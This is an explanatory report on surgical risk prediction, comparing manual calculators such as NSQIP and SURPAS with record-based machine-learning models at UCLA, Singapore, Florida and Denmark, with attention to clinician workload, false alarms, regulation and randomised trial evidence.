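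The amount of earlier care matters most for record-based models. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have serious undiagnosed illnesses, and the model will predict that person's risk as if those illnesses were absent. Filling in missing laboratory results with the median, as the Florida software does, can add to the problem. At Partner 6, 26% of the training patients and 31% of the test patients had no insurance, and many of them may have had little earlier care. A clinician using a manual calculator can ask such a patient about breathlessness or chest pain and choose the ASA class accordingly. A hospital could check for this problem by comparing predicted and observed rates in patients with no visits in the year before surgery.

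## How much work does each kind of tool make for clinicians and hospitals?

Clinicians have to spend time typing each patient's details into a manual calculator. A machine-learning model removes the typing, but a hospital needs engineers to set it up and maintain it, and clinicians still have to check the patients it flags. No published study seems to have measured either workload properly. The best evidence comes from surveys, interviews and a detailed account of one model that ran at UCLA.

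### Filling in the NSQIP calculator

The NSQIP calculator is a web form with four steps. It needs the procedure's CPT code and 20 facts about the patient. To use it for the invented bowel cancer patient, her surgeon would have to:

1. find the right CPT code, which depends on details such as whether the surgery is open or keyhole
2. look through her record for the other answers, and ask her about anything missing
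3. enter the answers
4. read the results and copy them into her notes.

The second step probably takes the longest. The patient's age and diabetes tablets are easy to find, but the surgeon has to judge whether she is still independent if her daughter does the shopping. ACS says users can enter the information quickly but gives no figure in minutes, and there seems to be no published study that timed the task.

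In *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* (Rosen, Bader and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 emergency surgeons in one US health system, one surgeon says that calculators take only a few minutes, but that even this can feel prohibitive on a busy day. *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools* (Pradhan, Dyas and colleagues, 2022) notes that a surgeon in a busy clinic may have 15 minutes for the whole appointment. A five-minute form would take up a third of that time.

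Two studies timed people finding specified facts in cancer patients' documents. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* describes one of them, a breast cancer study. The other, *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, used artificial letters.

| Documents | Facts per patient | Time per patient | Time for 20 facts at the same speed |
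|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 26 | 15.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Artificial letters | 14 | 3.3 minutes | 5 minutes |

These figures suggest that someone who has never met the patient might need 5 to 12 minutes to find the calculator's inputs. A surgeon who has just examined the patient already knows many of them and would probably be faster.

Language models did the same work much faster. GPT-4 took 1.2 minutes per breast cancer patient, and another model processed all 40 artificial letters in 3.7 minutes. Software could therefore do most of the reading, but a clinician would still need to check the answers.

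### How often surgeons use calculators

Most surgeons know about the NSQIP calculator, but few use it for most of their patients. Miller, Azar and colleagues surveyed 99 surgeons and senior trainees at seven US academic institutions in 2021 (*Current use of the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program surgical risk calculator*, 2023). In the previous month, 74% had used the calculator. Of those, about half had used it in fewer than a fifth of their discussions with patients before surgery, and only about 15% had used it in two fifths or more.

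They used it more for patients whose outcome was harder to predict. On average, they reported using it for 37% of patients aged 65 or over and 13% of younger ones. For patients who already needed help with daily activities, the figure was 41%, compared with 7% for independent patients.

Pradhan and colleagues found a similar pattern among 120 surgeons and trainees in Colorado. Only 21% used online calculators most or all of the time, while 73% relied that often on their own experience. However, 70% said they would be more likely to use a calculator when they wanted to dissuade a patient or family from surgery.

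In both surveys, at least half of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may be more interested in calculators than their colleagues. Use also varies between specialties. In *Risk assessment in aortic aneurysm repair by medical specialists*, half of the 32 specialists never used a risk tool, and 16% used one routinely.

The two larger surveys found different main barriers to use. In Colorado, 66% of respondents rated the time required as a moderate or significant barrier, a higher share than for any other barrier. In the seven-institution survey, the most common barrier was that the result did not affect the decision to operate, and fewer respondents cited the time needed to enter data. The Colorado questionnaire did not list lack of influence on decisions as an option, which may partly explain why time ranked first. A quicker form might therefore increase use by less than the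 Colorado figures suggest.

*Emergency Laparotomy Risk Assessment*, an interview study of surgeons and trainees, found that some filled in a calculator easily on their phones while others had never used one. Consultants expected junior doctors to fill in the calculator, but junior doctors change jobs often, so each new group needs training. Some junior doctors decided whether to use one based on what they knew about the surgeon on call.

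US surgeons now have a financial reason to discuss risk. In 2013, Bilimoria and colleagues expected Medicare to start rewarding surgeons who discussed calculated risks with patients before planned surgery. MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Quality Measure 358* describes such a measure, which is part of a Medicare scheme that links pay to quality. The measure covers non-emergency surgery, and clinicians who report it must do so for each procedure, which adds some paperwork.

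### Different users, different answers

Manual entry also makes the result depend on who fills in the form. Vernooij, Roovers and colleagues (2024), in *An interrater reliability analysis of preoperative mortality risk calculators*, asked five anaesthetists at a Dutch hospital to calculate the risk of death for the same 34 patients. Each used the NSQIP calculator, SORT and POSPOM, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital.

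Vernooij and colleagues measured agreement between users with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every user gets the same result for each patient and close to 0 if the users differ from each other as much as the patients do. They rated agreement as moderate for the NSQIP calculator (0.65) and POSPOM (0.63), and poor for SORT (0.46).

For the NSQIP calculator, the anaesthetists disagreed most about breathlessness. Their agreement on that question was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about the patient's sex, at 0.83. That question needs no interpretation, so some of them must have clicked the wrong answer.

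This test was hard because none of the five used risk calculators regularly or had formal training in them, and a hospital team had already identified the patients as difficult cases. But it was easier than normal practice in one way, because all five received the same information, including the patient's ASA class. In a clinic, each would have had to collect the facts and choose the class. Bilimoria and colleagues reported high agreement between surgeons, but on how far to adjust a finished estimate, not on how to fill in the form.

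The NSQIP calculator was built on registry data collected by trained reviewers, who disagree with auditors on only about 2% of entries. When the calculator is used, though, the people entering the data are busy clinicians who may never have seen the registry's definitions. A machine-learning model gives the same result each time it reads the same record, even if the record is wrong.

### The college's terms of use

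Vernooij and colleagues recommend building calculators into health records to reduce entry errors. In Colorado, 81% of the surgeons said a calculator would be very or extremely useful if it filled in automatically from the record. One surgeon in the survey by Miller and colleagues suggested that software could fill in the answers and let the surgeon correct them.

The American College of Surgeons' terms for the NSQIP calculator ban integration and automation, so a health record system may only open the calculator in a new browser window, with its original form and branding. A hospital that used a language model to read the record and submit the form would very probably break these terms.

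Some of the typing is therefore the result of a licensing choice. The record usually already holds the patient's age, sex, height, weight and medicines, but a surgeon has to enter some of that information again. The terms don't explain the ban. One possible reason is that automatically collected answers would be less reliable than those of the registry's reviewers, and the resulting percentages would still carry the college's name.

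In July 2025, the American College of Surgeons (2025) announced that it would use a platform from Epic, a large supplier of health record systems, to automate data capture for the NSQIP registry over the following year. If this works, hospitals will spend less time supplying the data behind the calculator, but surgeons will still have to type in their own patients' details.

A team at the University of Colorado built a calculator called SURPAS from the NSQIP registry and published its formulas, so any hospital can add it to its own record system. It has only eight inputs, including age, ASA class and the risk of the procedure. According to *Refining the predictive variables in the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)*, staff need to enter only five of them by hand. The software can also write the result into the patient's notes.

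Pradhan and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop SURPAS, estimate that it takes a few minutes, but they did not time it either. In a trial run with 197 patients, clinicians described data entry as easy (Bronsert, Lambert-Kerzner and colleagues, 2020, *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)*). But eight patients had missing or incomplete data, and three had operations whose codes SURPAS did not include.

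### How UCLA moved the work to engineers

A record-based model removes the typing but adds other tasks. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes these tasks at Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center. The model, a random forest that predicted death in hospital after surgery, ran there from May 2021 to December 2023.

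The original version of the model used 58 features from the health record. In the live version, each feature needed its own connection to a database that updated during the day and had limited capacity, so the team cut the list to 32. Most of the removed features were timestamps that had little effect on the predictions. The team also removed the patient's location before surgery, because the record sometimes gave a general "perioperative" location for patients who had come from a ward or intensive care.

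Losing the procedure code was more serious. The original model had used it, but the code did not enter the record until after the operation, so the model's published accuracy depended partly on information that was unavailable before surgery. A surgeon who fills in the NSQIP calculator supplies this information by choosing the code for the planned operation. Automation saves a few seconds of typing, but it can leave the model without one of the best predictors of risk.

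The live system worked like this:

1. Every 15 minutes, software updated the list of inpatients who were due to have surgery.
2. Every six hours, it collected and checked the 32 features for those patients.
3. The model calculated a score from 0 to 1.
4. If the score was above 0.5, the software sent it to the health record, and the patient appeared on a list headed "High Risk for Mortality".

A blood result that arrived just after an update could take almost six hours to affect the score. This delay matters little for an operation the next day, but it could be too long in an emergency. On average, the system sent its results 16.4 hours before surgery.

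The team chose a cutoff score of 0.5 partly because it produced a manageable number of patients each day. The score is enough for drawing up a list, but a surgeon could not use it to tell a patient her chance of dying, because a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% risk of death.

The live model's AUROC was 0.874 in the article's abstract and 0.870 in its main text, down from 0.925 for the 58-feature model. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the 26 missing features, because the patients also differed. The original test included outpatients, who are mostly at low risk and easy to rank below the sickest inpatients. The live test covered only inpatients at the hospital with the more serious cases.

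The live model still ranked patients better than the ASA class, which had an AUROC of 0.814. Wingert and colleagues also say the model was better calibrated, based on Brier scores of 0.124 for the model and 8.545 for the ASA class. That comparison is meaningless because a Brier score can't be above 1 when the predictions are probabilities. The calculation seems to have treated ASA class III as a risk of 300%.

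### Keeping a model running

The UCLA team also had to build error checks, backups and alerts for failed data transfers. Someone has to maintain a model for as long as it runs, because a hospital may rename a blood test or change how staff record a diagnosis. The college maintains the NSQIP calculator centrally for all its users.

Retraining can also make a model underestimate the risk to patients who need extra care. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with a 10% risk of death, and extra care reduces the number of deaths from 10 to 5. If engineers retrain the model on these results, it will predict a 5% risk for similar patients and may stop flagging them, so they would lose the extra care. Because of this problem, which Wingert and colleagues warn about, somebody has to record what clinicians did as well as what happened to the patients.

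The article does not give staffing or costs, but a rough calculation shows why the number of operations matters. The hospital had about 15,600 operations a year while the model was in use. If somebody spent five minutes filling in a form for each one, that would take 1,300 hours a year, or about 70% of a full-time job. If the automatic system needed two full-time engineers, it would take more hours than it saved. Pittsburgh's hospital system, where a machine-learning model runs automatically every day, has more than 200,000 operations a year. Filling in forms there would take over nine full-time jobs, so an automatic system that needed two engineers would save time.

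The surveys show that staff don't fill in a form for every patient, so in most hospitals an automatic model would save clinicians little time. Its practical advantage would be producing estimates for the many patients who currently get none.

### What UCLA's anaesthetists did with the list

From March 2022, UCLA asked an anaesthetist to review the high-risk list during weekday shifts. About ten people took turns in this role, which also included covering the recovery area and helping with difficult airways. The list came without alerts or treatment recommendations.

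The health record linked to a three-question survey about each flagged patient. The response rate was 9.4%. Anaesthetists reported evaluating 260 cases and acting before surgery in 35 of them, about one in seven. They ordered more tests, treated a problem first, recommended a type of anaesthetic or spoke to the surgical team.

Nobody knows what happened in the cases without a survey. The anaesthetists may have acted on some of them but not had time to fill in the form, or they may never have opened the list. The tool needed no typing, but it still produced a form that most users did not complete.

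Hospital deaths did not change significantly while the list was in use or afterwards, either among high-risk patients or among all surgical inpatients. This is weak evidence against the model itself, because the study had no control group and few clinicians seem to have acted on the list. Wingert and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot did not demonstrate clinical value. They add that there is often no obvious treatment for patients with a high predicted risk of death, and that predicting more specific problems might be more useful. For example, clinicians could avoid giving certain drugs to a patient at high risk of kidney injury.

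### Unclear instructions in Singapore

Singapore General Hospital has used a machine-learning model called CARES-ML since 2023. It predicts death within 30 days and stays of more than 24 hours in intensive care. According to the hospital's *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient’s surgery risk* (2023), the model takes the patient's medical history, test results and ASA class from the hospital's system. A clinician still has to assign the ASA class.

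Hairil Rizal, the anaesthetist who led the project, said in Goh (2023), *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks*, that AI can go through large amounts of data "within a few seconds". The tool's users described a different kind of workload in interviews reported by Thai and Lum (2026), which were held with 27 nurses and doctors from the hospital's pre-admission centre between February and August 2025.

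The staff thought CARES-ML was promising for patients whose risk was unclear, but of little help in routine cases. They had several complaints:

- **Instructions.** The hospital had not made clear what they should do about a given result. Many results were generic and added little to their own judgement, so using the tool felt like a procedure to complete.
- **Inputs.** They couldn't see what had gone into a prediction, and they knew of little evidence that the tool improved outcomes, which the hospital was still studying.
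- **Interface.** Information was scattered across the system, and training was inconsistent. Both made the tool more tiring to use.
- **Ownership.** Staff were unsure whose job it was to act on a result, and the hierarchy between professions made this worse.

The interviews come from one department and record what staff thought, not how long tasks took. But the complaints fit what happened at UCLA, where a list of patients also came without instructions. They suggest that a hospital could fix some of the problems without changing the model, for instance by having a nurse book an anaesthetist's appointment for every patient above a certain score.

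Developers may not notice what clinicians need from a tool. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) draws on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result, while the experts concentrated on technical details and performance figures. The clinicians also said they had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. The study covers AI tools in general rather than surgical ones.

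### What false alarms cost

Every flag takes staff time, whether or not the patient later has a complication. Someone has to open the record, decide whether the flag makes sense, and perhaps order a test or call the surgeon. No study seems to have measured how long staff spend on flags from surgical risk models, but the UCLA figures allow an estimate.

The table applies the published sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients, of whom 18 die, the same death rate as when the model was live. It assumes five minutes for each flag.

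| | UCLA model | ASA class |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die and are flagged | 15 | 12 |
| Survivors who are flagged | 246 | 160 |
| Staff time for all flags | 22 hours | 14 hours |

The model identifies about three more of the patients who die, but using it takes more than seven extra hours of staff time. Only about 6% of the patients it flags die. The extra hours may be well spent, but only if the added attention can save one of those three patients. The anaesthetist assigns the ASA class anyway, usually after seeing the patient, so a flag based on that class may need less checking.

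These figures use the cut-off that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. The live system used a stricter cut-off and flagged about four cases a day. Of the 3,858 cases it flagged, 39% did not go on to surgery. Some of the time spent reviewing those cases was probably wasted, although some reviews may have led to a dangerous operation being cancelled.

Reviewing flags takes more time in a larger system. At ten minutes each, Pittsburgh's 54 or so flags a day would take nine hours. Acting on them can also affect care, since an unnecessary heart scan can delay surgery, and an intensive care bed booked for one patient is unavailable to others. If most flags don't lead to useful changes in care, staff may stop reading them carefully and miss the important ones.

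Someone with a 10% risk of death will probably survive but may still benefit from a careful assessment, so flagging a patient who survives is not always a false alarm. Flags waste effort when the anaesthetist learns nothing new from them or when nobody can act on them. Manual calculators produce fewer such flags, mainly because clinicians choose when to use them and tend to do so when they are already worried.

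### Rules for risk software

Regulation can add more work. Device rules in the United States and the European Union depend mainly on what software is for, not on whether a person types in the data. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software for health professionals from medical device rules. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and users must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. A short calculator can meet that last condition more easily than a model with thousands of inputs. The Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the conditions in the law still apply. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before a company can sell it. A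 hospital that builds a model for its own patients can avoid that assessment if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as human oversight and record-keeping for AI in devices that need an outside assessment, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

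## Do risk predictions change decisions or outcomes?

There is little good evidence so far that risk predictions change decisions or outcomes. In a randomised trial in St Louis, clinicians who saw a machine-learning model's predictions were not significantly better than those who didn't at telling which patients would die or develop kidney injury. A much larger trial at the same hospital, which used such predictions as one part of a remote support service, found no effect on patients' outcomes. Some hospitals have reported fewer complications after introducing a risk score, but not in randomised trials. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether the NSQIP calculator improves outcomes.

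### From a score to a benefit

A prediction helps a patient only if someone sees it, it differs from what that person already believed, and there is an effective action and enough time to take it. The table starts with 100 patients who will die after surgery unless their care changes. The 85% is the share of deaths that the Pittsburgh model flagged, and the other percentages are invented.

| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left |
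|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 85% | 85 |
| A clinician reads the flag | 50% | 43 |
| The clinician had not already recognised the risk | 25% | 11 |
| An effective action exists, and there is time for it | 50% | 5 |
| The action prevents the death | 20% | 1 |

In this example, the tool saves about one patient in 100. A more accurate model that flagged 95 of the 100 would save about 0.1 more, while getting clinicians to read every flag would save one more.

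There is often little time to act on a prediction before surgery. UCLA's list of high-risk patients appeared in the medical record about 16 hours before surgery on average, which is enough time to order a blood test or book an intensive care bed, but not for several weeks of exercise training.

Clinicians may also not know what to do about a high score. MySurgeryRisk lists the three features that contributed most to each prediction, but Ren and colleagues warn that these features may not cause the complication. In the Pittsburgh model, for instance, a missing magnesium result lowered the predicted risk of death, but skipping the test would not make anyone safer. For the newest version of MySurgeryRisk, Ren and colleagues suggest responding to a high score with help from a geriatrician, nutritional support or an exercise programme. They have a plan for introducing this but no results yet.

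### What clinicians already know

Surgeons usually start with their own opinion of a patient's risk. In the interviews for *Surgeons’ views on preoperative medical evaluation*, they described judging risk by "a gestalt" or "the eyeball test", and none used a calculator regularly. One said "I still trust myself more" if another doctor's assessment differed.

Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tried to measure how well surgeons judge risk, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023). Just before an operation, they texted the surgeon to ask whether the patient's risk of complications or death was lower than average, average or higher than average, and they collected answers for 216 patients. They also built a model from the records of 9,182 general surgery patients at the hospital,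 using the same kind of data as the NSQIP calculator.

The surgeons' answers had an AUROC of 0.70 for any complication, compared with 0.83 for the NSQIP-based model. Combining the two gave 0.83 again, so the surgeons' answers did not improve the model's ranking of patients. One reason may be that the calculator's inputs already include clinical judgement, through the ASA class. Gabriel Brat, the senior researcher, said that clinicians add value by supplying information the calculator lacks, which may be true for unusual patients.

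The comparison was somewhat unfair to the surgeons because they had only three possible answers. They gave both patients the same answer in about 39% of pairs, which limited their AUROC. Most were also trauma and emergency surgeons, who may have known their patients for only a few hours. Senior surgeons predicted outcomes more accurately than trainees.

### Physicians against MySurgeryRisk

The University of Florida team has compared MySurgeryRisk with physicians twice, with quite different results. The first study, *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (Brennan, Puri and colleagues, 2018), used summaries of 150 past patients. Twenty intensive care physicians each read 8 to 10 summaries and estimated the risk of six outcomes. They then saw the model's scores, with the main reasons for each, and estimated the risks again.

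The physicians' first estimates had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69, so for at least one outcome they were no better than chance. The model was significantly better for every outcome except heart complications. After the physicians saw the model's scores, their AUROCs rose by 2% to 5% for every outcome except death, but only the rise for heart complications was statistically significant.

Brennan and colleagues also counted the patients whom physicians moved into the right risk group and subtracted those they moved into the wrong one. The net improvement was 12.4% for kidney injury and 16% for a long stay in intensive care, both statistically significant. Physicians who tended to answer on instinct in a short reasoning test seemed to change their estimates less, though the study was too small to test this properly.

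In 75 of 900 comparisons, the physician and the model differed by at least 40 points on a 100-point scale. According to the article, the model was usually right in these cases, but the reported counts can't all be correct. The article reports that patients had the complication in 608 of the 900 comparisons, although no complication affected more than 49% of patients. The labels for patients with and without complications may be swapped.

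This test was hard for the physicians because they had never met the patients. In the team's 2022 study, surgeons judging their own patients did much better, predicting most outcomes about as well as the model. Seeing the model's predictions did not significantly change the surgeons' performance, even for blood clots, where their AUROC stayed at 0.60 although the model had predicted far better.

The surgeons were shown better information about clots and seem not to have used it. But if clots were as common among these 100 patients as in the rest of the study, only about six patients had one, so the model's advantage is uncertain too. Ren and colleagues think the platform is unlikely to help experienced surgeons who already predict complications accurately. If they are right, it may help most with trainees, or with complications that surgeons find hard to predict.

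### Showing patients a manual calculator

A calculator could help a patient even if the surgeon learns nothing new from it, because the patient may not have known the risk. Bronsert and colleagues report that in the Colorado pilot of the short SURPAS calculator, patients found it helpful whatever their level of risk, while clinicians found it more helpful for higher-risk patients. Surgeons also estimated those patients' risk less accurately on their own.

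The pilot was not a randomised trial, and people can find a number helpful without changing their decision. The surveys of US surgeons suggest that they often decide before using a calculator, and are more willing to use one when they want to talk a patient out of surgery. Using a calculator this way may improve the surgeon's explanation without changing the plan.

Researchers could test whether risk predictions change patients' decisions by randomly choosing which patients see their risk percentages. They could then count how many in each group choose a smaller operation or none, and ask patients months later whether they understood the risk and whether they regret their choice.

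### What the randomised trials test

*Machine learning-augmented interventions in perioperative care* (Mehta, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed randomised trials because evidence was lacking on the overall effect of machine learning in surgical care. Four trials are directly relevant to risk prediction. Washington University in St Louis has completed two, and teams in Singapore and Denmark have designed the others. The conclusions each trial can support depend on what it assigns at random.

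| Trial | What researchers assign at random | What differs between the groups | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periop ORACLE, St Louis | Reviews of patients' records | Whether the reviewer sees the model's predictions | 5,071 |
| TECTONICS, St Louis | Operating rooms, each day | Whether a remote team advises the anaesthetist | 71,927 |
| IMAGINATIVE, Singapore | Patients | Whether the CARES-ML score appears on the assessment form | 9,200 planned |
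| AIDPRO-CRC, Denmark | Patients | Whether the surgeon judges risk with a model's help | 1,200 planned |

### Periop ORACLE: do clinicians predict better with a model?

Periop ORACLE took place inside the larger TECTONICS trial, which according to the *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* allowed the team to collect many clinicians' predictions efficiently. The clinicians were 89 anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists who reviewed records from a remote support centre. They estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days and of developing acute kidney injury within seven. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) gives these results:

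| Outcome | AUROC without the model | AUROC with the model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the article concludes that the model did not improve clinicians' performance. That conclusion seems too strong for kidney injury, where the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.09. The result for deaths is even less certain, because only 98 patients died.

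*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a 2026 review, attributes the result to clinicians anchoring to their own predictions. Anchoring can be only part of the explanation, because the clinicians' predictions did move towards the model's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model on kidney injury was 0.54 when they could not see its predictions and 0.79 when they could. For death, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.75.

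Given the 0.62, another possible explanation is that the model's predictions in many cases added no new information. Even when clinicians had not seen the predictions, their own judgments of who was likely to die already matched them fairly well.

### TECTONICS: does remote support improve outcomes?

TECTONICS tested a service called the Anesthesiology Control Tower. Its staff worked in a room with live data from the operating theatres, and they reviewed anaesthetic plans, watched for alerts and sent advice to colleagues. They could also see a machine-learning model's predictions of each patient's risk of several complications, but they used their own judgement to choose which patients to review.

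Each day between July 2019 and January 2023, a computer randomly assigned every operating room to remote support or usual care. King, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, found almost identical results in the two groups:

| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
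| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% |

The trial had enough patients to rule out a large overall effect on kidney injury, with a confidence interval from 8% fewer cases to 6% more. But the staff sent no advice about most patients in the support group. They reviewed about a third of the cases and sent recommendations after a review in 27%. In a sample of contacts that researchers checked, clinicians in the operating room had followed the advice in about half.

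Reviews may therefore have changed the care of about one patient in seven. If those patients were at average risk and the advice prevented a fifth of their deaths, deaths in the whole group would fall by only about 3%. The trial could not have detected a drop that small, because its confidence interval for deaths runs from 13% fewer to 16% more.

The usual-care group may also have benefited. Many of the hospital's anaesthetists took turns in the control tower and treated patients in both groups, so they could apply what they had learned to everyone.

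TECTONICS is strong evidence that this service had little effect on outcomes at this hospital. It provides little evidence about risk prediction before surgery, because the service started after the patient and surgeon had decided to operate. Both groups would probably have had similar outcomes whether or not the model was accurate.

### Singapore's trial of CARES-ML

The Singapore trial is a more direct test, because staff see the score while they are still preparing the patient. SingHealth's *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care* describes a plan to enrol 9,200 adults having non-emergency surgery at Singapore General Hospital. The assessment form will show staff the CARES-ML score and related advice for half of the patients, and will leave out the score for the rest.

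The team predicts that showing the score will cut deaths within a year by 30%, according to the copy of the trial's registry entry at Syfrah (2023). That is a large effect to expect from showing a score. Assuming 3% of the control group died, a trial of this size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a 30% reduction, but only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a 10% reduction. A 10% reduction would still be very worthwhile for such a cheap change.

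The trial's progress is unclear. Goh reported in 2023 that the hospital expected findings by 2026, and Ong, Abdullah and colleagues published the design in December 2024 in *Protocol for the impact of machine learning-based clinician decision support algorithims*. The hospital seems to have published no results by early December 2026. Copies of the registry entry from 2026 still list the trial as not yet recruiting, but the team last updated the entry in April 2023, so the trial may have started since. The entry gives an expected end date of December 2027.

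The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps SGH predict risk of complications after surgery* (2023) reported that the hospital was already using CARES-ML in all surgical risk assessments by June 2023. If so, the trial must withhold a familiar tool from half of the patients. Clinicians who have learned from it which patients are at risk may treat the control group differently too, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. The tool may also have less effect because many of the hospital staff interviewed did not know how to act on a result.

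### Denmark's care packages

A team at Zealand University Hospital in Denmark uses its model's estimate of each patient's risk of dying within a year of bowel cancer surgery to choose that patient's care. Patients at higher risk receive more intensive preparation, including exercise training and nutritional support. In a study of 1,000 patients, those whose care followed the model had 32–36% fewer complications, according to HospiMedica's *AI Tool Reduces Serious Complications and Readmissions After Colorectal Cancer Surgery*. University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a saving of about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

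Patients were not randomly assigned to the new care, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gain. The hospital also introduced the model and the extra care together, so exercise and better nutrition might have helped just as much if an experienced surgeon had chosen the patients.

Zealand University Hospital's new trial separates the effect of the model from the effect of the care packages. *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* describes four packages, from A for low-risk patients to D for those at very high risk. Every patient gets one. In one group the surgeon chooses it with the model's help, and in the other by clinical judgement alone. For example, a woman with bowel cancer might have her operation soon with package A or B, or spend two to four weeks building up her strength first with C or D.

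The trial was enrolling patients at seven hospitals in early 2026. It mainly aims to save money without making outcomes worse, because the team expects surgeons working alone to put too many patients in the expensive packages. The trial is large enough to detect a saving of about $95 per patient. The earlier study's figure of 18,000 kroner is roughly $2,800. The two figures may cover different costs, but the gap suggests that the team expects much more of the benefit to come from the packages than from the model.

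### Fewer complications after a new score

At UCLA, hospital deaths did not change significantly while the high-risk list was in use. A conference abstract from October 2025 reports a better result for another machine-learning model. The hospital's record system sent the surgeon an alert with the patient's score and a message the surgeon had to acknowledge. The researchers compared patients before and after the launch, both for surgeons with access to the score and for those without it.

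| Patients | Severe complications before | Severe complications after |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients of surgeons with access | 58.8% | 46% |
| Patients of surgeons without access | 37.2% | 39.4% |

The fall in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.029). Among high-risk patients who had open surgery, returns to the operating room also fell, from 17.6% to 5.5%. Deaths did not change significantly, and neither did results after keyhole or robotic surgery.

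Including surgeons without access is better than a before-and-after comparison alone, because it can reveal improvements that affected the whole hospital. But the two groups of patients were very different from the start, with severe complication rates of 58.8% and 37.2%. The surgeons with access may have worked in a different specialty or been keener to improve. If their department had also introduced a new recovery programme, its effect would look like an effect of the score.

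The mix of patients flagged as high-risk may also have changed. Suppose a model flags 100 patients before the launch, and 59 have severe complications. After the launch, staff record more diagnoses, so the model flags 100 equally sick patients plus 40 healthier ones, six of whom have severe complications. The complication rate among flagged patients falls from 59% to 46% (65 of 140), even though care has not improved.

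The study was small, with 483 patients in the group with access to the score, and the largest improvement was in a subgroup. The score may well have helped, but to show that, the hospital would need to randomize which surgeons or patients get it.

### When good care makes a model look wrong

If a prediction leads to effective care, the predicted death may not happen, and the model then looks less accurate. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, the model flags 100 with a 20% risk of death and predicts a 2% risk for the other 900. Both percentages are correct under ordinary care. The last column shows what happens if extra care prevents 12 of the 20 expected deaths among the flagged patients.

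| | Ordinary care | Extra care for flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among flagged patients | 20 | 8 |
| Deaths among other patients | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 20% | 8% |
| Share of deaths that the model flagged | 53% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The model predicted 38 deaths, but the hospital saved 12 lives, so only 26 patients died. The model now looks much less accurate than before, and a manager who saw only these figures might switch it off.

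If the hospital retrains the model on these results, similar patients may lose their extra care, as Wingert and colleagues at UCLA warned, and deaths among them would return to 20. The next retraining would raise their predicted risk again, so the hospital could alternate between giving these patients extra care and withdrawing it.

The opposite error is also possible. If a team limits treatment because of a high risk score, the patient may die partly as a result, and the prediction will look correct. If the surgeon decides not to operate, the patient drops out of the surgical data, and nobody finds out whether the operation would have gone well.

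Manual calculators can have the same problem, because the NSQIP registry includes patients whose surgeons used the calculator. The effect is probably small so far, since few surgeons use the calculator for most of their patients and it seldom changes their decisions. The problem would be more serious for any tool that changed care as much as the Danish study suggests.

Recording who received extra care only partly solves the problem. Clinicians give that care mainly to the sickest patients, so a model that includes it as an input may wrongly treat the care as a cause of harm. A safer method is to hide the score for a small, randomly chosen group and retrain the model on their results, though this becomes hard to justify once a trial has shown that the score saves lives. Singapore's control group could serve this purpose while the benefit is still unknown, because researchers can use its patients'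 outcomes to check how often CARES-ML is right when nobody acts on its score.
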